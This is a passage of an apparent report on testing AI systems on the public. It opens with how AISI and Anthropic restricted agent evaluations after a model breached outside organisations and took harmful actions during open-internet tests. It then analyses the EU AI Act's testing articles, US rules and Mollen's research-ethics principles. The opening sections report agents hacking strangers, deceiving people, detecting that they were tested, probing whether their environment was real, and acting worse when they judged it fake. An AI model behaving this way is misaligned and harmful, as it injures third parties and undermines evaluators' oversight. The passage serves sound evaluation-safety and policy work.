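Outsiders also have few ways to check the testers' accounts. Anthropic has agreed to an initial eight-week investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in October that METR's researchers would have the same access to internal systems as employees. AISI also plans a METR review. METR has its own tests to examine, and it reported that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties (METR, 2026).

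### What the testers stopped and restarted

AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert on 28 July and cut off internal access to its most capable models. It now requires staff to justify internet access for each test instead of allowing it by default. It is also introducing checks that each task can be solved as intended, and monitoring that can block actions during a test.

AISI admits it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough. The Zurich researchers made a related mistake when they changed their Reddit experiment after the ethics committee had considered it. With agents, the risk can change even if the design stays the same, because the next model is more capable. Approval for an open test should therefore expire whenever a new model arrives.

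Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. By 31 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the evaluations and most of the training were running again, but some environments still awaited manual review. Cybersecurity tests now have no internet access by default, and a monitor blocks attempts to get out, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asks outside testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false.

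These changes didn't cover every kind of test. Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations in October, after it found the police tip and other unintended uses of real websites.

### Sealed or open?

The case for open tests is that sealed ones miss some bad behavior. Anthropic's checks before release had not shown that Mythos 5 could behave this badly. Before models like these were widely available to the public, AISI's test revealed a kind of deception that had until recently been largely theoretical.

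Anthropic has since tried to reproduce the behaviour safely in a simulated internet. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, two newer models. But whenever a model did serious harm, it had first correctly concluded that the situation was in some way fake. Recognising the test may have made the models behave worse, whereas the usual worry is that it makes them behave better. A simulated test can therefore overstate or understate the harm a model would do in real use.

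An open test avoids some of this uncertainty by putting strangers at risk, and a small risk per run doesn't make that acceptable. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs and found six that had breached somebody's systems, or about one in 23,500. If every run carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one breach in 10,000 runs would be

1 − (1 − 1/23,500)^10,000 ≈ 35%

The real runs weren't independent, since four of the six were attacks on the same organisation. Even so, evaluators who repeat a test thousands of times should consider the risk of the whole series.

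### Designs in between

Project Vend used three precautions that could make other tests safer. Its customers took part willingly, Andon Labs stood in for the wholesalers, and in the second phase a person checked every purchase before it went ahead.

Willing participants could replace the strangers in a test like AISI's. AISI could pay experienced maintainers to look after decoy software projects for a few months, warn them that some contributors might be AI agents, and block the agents from reaching anything else. The warning would make the maintainers more suspicious than usual, so the test would underestimate how often deception works. It could still measure how often agents try it, which matters more for judging alignment. Companies could also volunteer their systems, but they can't consent for their customers, so they would have to replace the customers' records with invented ones.

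Copies of real services protect everybody, but they have to be convincing. Anthropic suspects that models can sometimes tell they are in a simulation, for instance when messages from supposed humans read as if a language model wrote them. Better copies would help but may not be enough. One of the models that reached the real internet spent a long time testing whether it was real and concluded that it was a complete replica. Anthropic thinks that training in so many simulations may lead models to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. Tests on a copy can probably measure what an agent is able to do, but they are weaker evidence of what it would do to real people.

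Holding actions for human approval lets an agent work with real information while a person decides what goes out, but nobody could review every action. One of the agents in Anthropic's incidents had taken more than 1,800 actions before it came across the company it attacked, and 122 runs of that length would require over 220,000 decisions. Reviewers would soon approve actions without reading them, much as Uber's safety driver stopped watching the road. It would be more realistic to hold only actions that affect someone outside the test, such as sending a message, submitting a form or publishing code. Even a harmless-looking form would then have waited for approval, and the Philadelphia police would not have received the tip.

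When researchers hold an action, they can see what the agent was about to do, but not what it would have done after a refusal or a reply. They could answer in the stranger's place and let the run continue, as Andon Labs did when it played the wholesaler. Replies written by a person would probably be more convincing than those from another model, but writing them would be too slow for thousands of runs.

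## What the law requires before an AI system is tested on the public

AISI and Anthropic wrote their own rules for testing agents and tightened them only after agents had reached strangers. The European Union has set rules in advance for some other AI systems. Articles 60 and 61 of its AI Act, adopted in 2024, set out what companies must do before they test a high-risk system on the public. The law firm Osborne Clarke's consolidated version, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the text as it has stood since July 2026.

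### Which tests the rules cover

The Act defines testing in real-world conditions as temporarily testing a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to collect data and check whether the system meets the Act's requirements (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 60a*).

Article 60 covers only high-risk systems that are not yet on the market. Some systems are high-risk because of what people use them for. Annex III of the Act lists these uses, which include employment, education, biometrics and critical infrastructure, according to the compliance website Tech Jacks Solutions. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device.

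A company's test doesn't count as putting the system on the market as long as the company follows the conditions in Article 60. This exemption lets it try the system on people before meeting all the requirements for high-risk systems.

Article 60 would not cover most of the chatbot and social media experiments in earlier sections, even if they took place in the EU. ChatGPT was already on the market when OpenAI tested its sycophantic update, and neither general chatbots nor social media feeds are on the high-risk list as such. The Act also exempts systems that researchers develop and use solely for science, so it might not apply to a secret persuasion experiment by academics.

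### What changed in July 2026

The amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The final text from the Council of the EU (2026) widens the range of systems that companies may test but does not change the conditions in Articles 60 and 61. Article 60, which used to cover only the uses in Annex III, now also covers AI in products such as medical devices. Any other testing rules for those products still apply. A new Article 60a lets each member state permit tests of AI in a further group of products, including cars, aircraft and machinery, if it first adopts a framework with most of the same safeguards.

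The Act applies from 2 August 2026, with some exceptions, according to KAN's *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024). The exceptions include the main requirements for high-risk systems but not the testing rules.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Articles 60 and 61, on testing |
| 2 December 2027 | Main requirements for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring |
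| 2 August 2028 | Main requirements for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

Until December 2027, a company can sell a hiring tool without meeting the high-risk requirements, so it has little reason to seek approval for a test. Job applicants would then have fewer protections under the AI Act when the finished tool is used on them than they would in a trial, though data protection and discrimination law would still apply. If the company never significantly changes the tool's design, it may never have to meet the requirements for its private customers. The article that defines "high-risk" doesn't apply until December 2027 either, so it is arguable whether Article 60 binds anyone yet.

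### A hiring tool on trial

Suppose that a company has built a tool that ranks job applications, and a supermarket chain wants to try it on 2,000 people applying for shop jobs. If both follow Article 60, the trial goes like this:

1. The company writes a testing plan that covers the trial's aims, methods, location, participants, length and monitoring. It sends the plan to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act.
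2. It waits for approval. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the company may go ahead, unless national law requires an explicit decision.
3. It registers the trial in an EU database under a unique identification number.
4. It gives the supermarket instructions and signs an agreement on who is responsible for what.
5. It obtains dated, documented consent from each applicant before the tool ranks them, and gives each a copy.
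6. During the trial, qualified people from both companies supervise the tool. They must be able to reverse or disregard any ranking.
7. If a serious incident occurs, the company reports it and fixes the problem at once. If it can't, it must suspend the trial until it can, or end it.
8. The trial ends within six months. The company may extend it by another six if it notifies the authority first and explains why. Afterwards it reports the final outcome.

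A company from outside the EU also needs a legal representative in the EU. Article 60 doesn't require an ethics board, but any ethics review that other laws require still applies.

The consent form must include the trial's identification number, but only the authorities can see the trial's registration in the database unless the company agrees to make it public. Without that agreement, an applicant who wants to know what the company told the regulator would have to ask.

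The sixth step is difficult in hiring because once the supermarket has filled a job, it can't easily undo the rejection of someone the tool ranked too low. The company could start in shadow mode, where the tool ranks applications but recruiters decide as usual without seeing the rankings. Nobody would lose a job because of the tool, but the trial wouldn't show whether recruiters trust it too much. In a second stage, a recruiter could read every low-ranked application before the supermarket sends any rejections.

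Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. If the tool illegally marked down women, that would probably qualify. The company would have to report it as soon as it found a likely link to the tool, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The deadlines help with bias only if someone compares the rankings of men and women during the trial, because no single applicant can see a pattern.

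The national authority can inspect the trial without warning, demand changes, or suspend or end it. If the company also built the general-purpose model the tool runs on, the EU's AI Office supervises the tool instead. The company is liable under existing law for any damage the trial causes. An applicant who sued would probably still have to show that the tool caused her a loss, which is hard when dozens of people applied for the same job.

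### Can an applicant refuse?

Article 61 requires freely given consent. The company must tell each applicant what the trial is for, what inconvenience it may cause, how long it lasts and how to ask for a ranking to be reversed. She may refuse, or withdraw at any time without giving a reason, and neither choice may put her at a disadvantage. She may also demand the immediate and permanent deletion of her data, although withdrawing doesn't affect what the company has already done.

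In practice, someone who needs the job may be afraid to refuse. She doesn't know whether the recruiter will hold it against her, and if she is rejected, she can't find out whether that was the reason. The supermarket could reduce this fear by letting the tool's maker collect consent and hide the answers from everyone who makes hiring decisions. This is easy in shadow mode, when recruiters don't see the rankings, but once they do, they can tell from a missing ranking that the applicant refused.

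Refusing also doesn't fully protect her. If the tool ranks a rival too highly and he gets the job, the trial has harmed her although she took no part in it. The Act requires the company to get consent from "subjects", meaning people who participate in the trial, so it probably doesn't need hers. The supermarket could avoid this problem by using the tool only for vacancies where every applicant has agreed.

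Article 60a raises the same problem for road tests, because it is unclear whether a pedestrian crossing in front of a test car counts as a participant. If she does, the company needs her consent and can hardly test at all. That would defeat the purpose of the article, so it seems more likely that she doesn't count and the company can test without asking her. Article 60a also drops the requirement that decisions be reversible, presumably because a collision can't be reversed.

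The Act requires appropriate protection for people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, but doesn't mention those who are vulnerable because they are unemployed. An authority may waive both the protection requirement and the time limit in a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which it supervises a company's development work.

The right to refuse can make a trial less informative about the people most at risk. Suppose that 200 of the 2,000 applicants have a disability and half of them refuse. If reviewers find no unfair rejections among the other 100, the rate could still be as high as 3% by the rule of three. It could be higher among those who refused, perhaps because bad experiences with such software had made them wary. This doesn't justify overriding their refusal. The company could instead recruit disabled people separately and pay them to submit invented applications, so that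 a bad ranking wouldn't lose them a real job.

Article 60 allows testing without consent only by police and other law enforcement bodies, and only if asking for consent would make the test impossible, as it might with software that looks for suspects in a crowd. Neither the test nor its outcome may have any negative effect on the people involved, and the police must delete those people's data afterwards. Read strictly, the ban on negative effects means officers couldn't stop someone because the system under test had picked them out.

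### The United States regulates by funding and product

The United States has no general federal law on testing AI systems on the public. The Common Rule covers research on people when a federal agency conducts or funds it. It defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. It applies when researchers collect data about living people by interacting with them or changing something in their surroundings, or when they use identifiable private information. Many universities send all their research on people to the same ethics boards, whoever pays for it.

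A company that experiments on its own users with its own money usually falls outside the Common Rule, however risky the experiment. It can also argue that it wants to improve a product rather than add to general knowledge, but it rarely needs to, because private funding is usually enough to keep the experiment outside the rule. States can go further, as Maryland does by applying the federal rules to all research on people within the state.

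If the supermarket trial were run in the United States with private money, no federal body would have to approve it in advance. Discrimination law would still apply, and New York City requires a bias audit and notice to applicants before an employer uses an automated hiring tool. If a university ran the same trial with a federal grant, an ethics board would have to review it first, even though the risk to applicants would be the same.

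A company that tests a medical device on patients generally needs an ethics board's approval and the patients' informed consent, even if it funds the study itself. If the device poses a significant risk, the company must also apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and may start after 30 days unless the FDA objects. These rules cover software that legally counts as a device. Some software that advises clinicians doesn't count, mainly when clinicians can check the reasons for its recommendations themselves. A company may therefore be exempt because of how its software presents advice, even though clinicians don't always check those reasons.

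### Mollen's four principles

In *LLMs beyond the lab*, Mollen (2025), a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, examines tests like these by the standards of medical ethics. He accepts that researchers need real-world tests, and that a small, closely watched test should do less damage than a full release. But he argues that such tests do not easily meet four long-established principles of research ethics.

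Mollen argues that avoiding harm is difficult partly because researchers may be unable to identify everyone a test affects, and so can't compensate everyone it harms. He also doubts that finding a problem early will lead to a repair, since developers can't redesign a language model as easily as a toaster, and an organisation that only rents access can't change the model at all. His point about identification is stronger. Even a customer who rents a model can change its instructions or stop using it, and OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update within days. Finding the people who had already followed the update's bad advice would have been much harder.

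Doing good means that a test should benefit society. Mollen worries that companies now choose most of the questions and may neglect unprofitable ones. The supermarket will want to know whether the tool saves recruiters time, but it has less reason to find out whether the applicants it rejected would have done the job well.

Respect for autonomy requires that people know about a test and can avoid it. Mollen asks how anyone can meaningfully opt out when the test takes place at work or in a government office. The consent required by Article 61 ensures that people know about the test, but a job applicant who refuses may have no other employer to turn to. Mollen also asks how people can keep control of their data once a company has collected it.

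Justice concerns who bears the risks and who gets the benefits. Mollen expects researchers to be drawn to places with little oversight and to people who know little about the risks. Companies may then keep the results private. A public body that runs its own test may still mainly benefit the supplier if it comes to depend on the supplier's product. In the hiring trial, applicants for low-paid work bear the risk, while the company and the supermarket get a better product. A fairer trial would include applicants for management jobs, publish its results, and offer a human review to anyone the tool ranked low.

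Uneven rules make this worse because research can move to wherever the requirements are weakest. Mollen gives the example of a company that collects data without the consent a university would need. Once the data are public, academics can use them without asking anyone for consent. In the Facebook emotion experiment, Cornell University's ethics board decided that the project didn't need its review because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes, although Cornell researchers had helped design it. A company could also pilot its hiring tool in a country with no testing rules and bring only the finished product to Europe.

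### Does review protect people or delay the discovery of harm?

Mollen concedes that mandatory review can encourage a checklist mentality, in which companies satisfy the formal conditions without thinking about the ethics, and that it creates work for the agencies that check compliance. He also discusses voluntary measures, such as ethics training, workshops and advice from independent boards. These may do more to make researchers care about ethics, but they don't protect anyone from a company that ignores them. He considers the two approaches compatible.

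The checklist objection applies to Article 60. The hiring company could meet every condition with a trial too small to detect discrimination, because the article doesn't require a minimum sample size or a primary outcome. The European Commission could require both when it specifies what a testing plan must contain. A plan also counts as approved if the authority doesn't respond, so an overworked authority may approve one without reading it. The Zurich ethics committee did examine the Reddit proposal, but it could only give advice.

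The other objection is that review slows the discovery of harm. This objection is stronger when the system is already in use. Suppose a chatbot with a million users seriously harms one in 10,000 of them each month, and a study would lead the company to fix it. If review delays the study by two months, another 200 people come to harm. But if the supermarket waits 30 days to start its trial, applicants go through the old hiring process for another month. That process may be unfair too, but a check on the plan is worth a month's delay.

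Review can also reveal harms sooner. Waters, in *Human Subjects Research*, recommends the methods of research on people even where no rule requires approval, partly for this reason. A company testing under Article 60 must report any serious incident it finds, whereas a company running an ordinary A/B test does not have to.

On balance, the case for binding review is strong when a test exposes people to a new risk that they can't easily refuse. Studies that only observe a product already in use need a quicker and lighter check, mainly of privacy. The rules should depend on what a study does to people, regardless of who runs or pays for it. Defenders of A/B testing rightly argue that if a test needs approval and a launch doesn't, a company can avoid review by launching to everyone. The EU will close much of that loophole for new hiring tools in December 2027, but the United States has no date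 for doing so.
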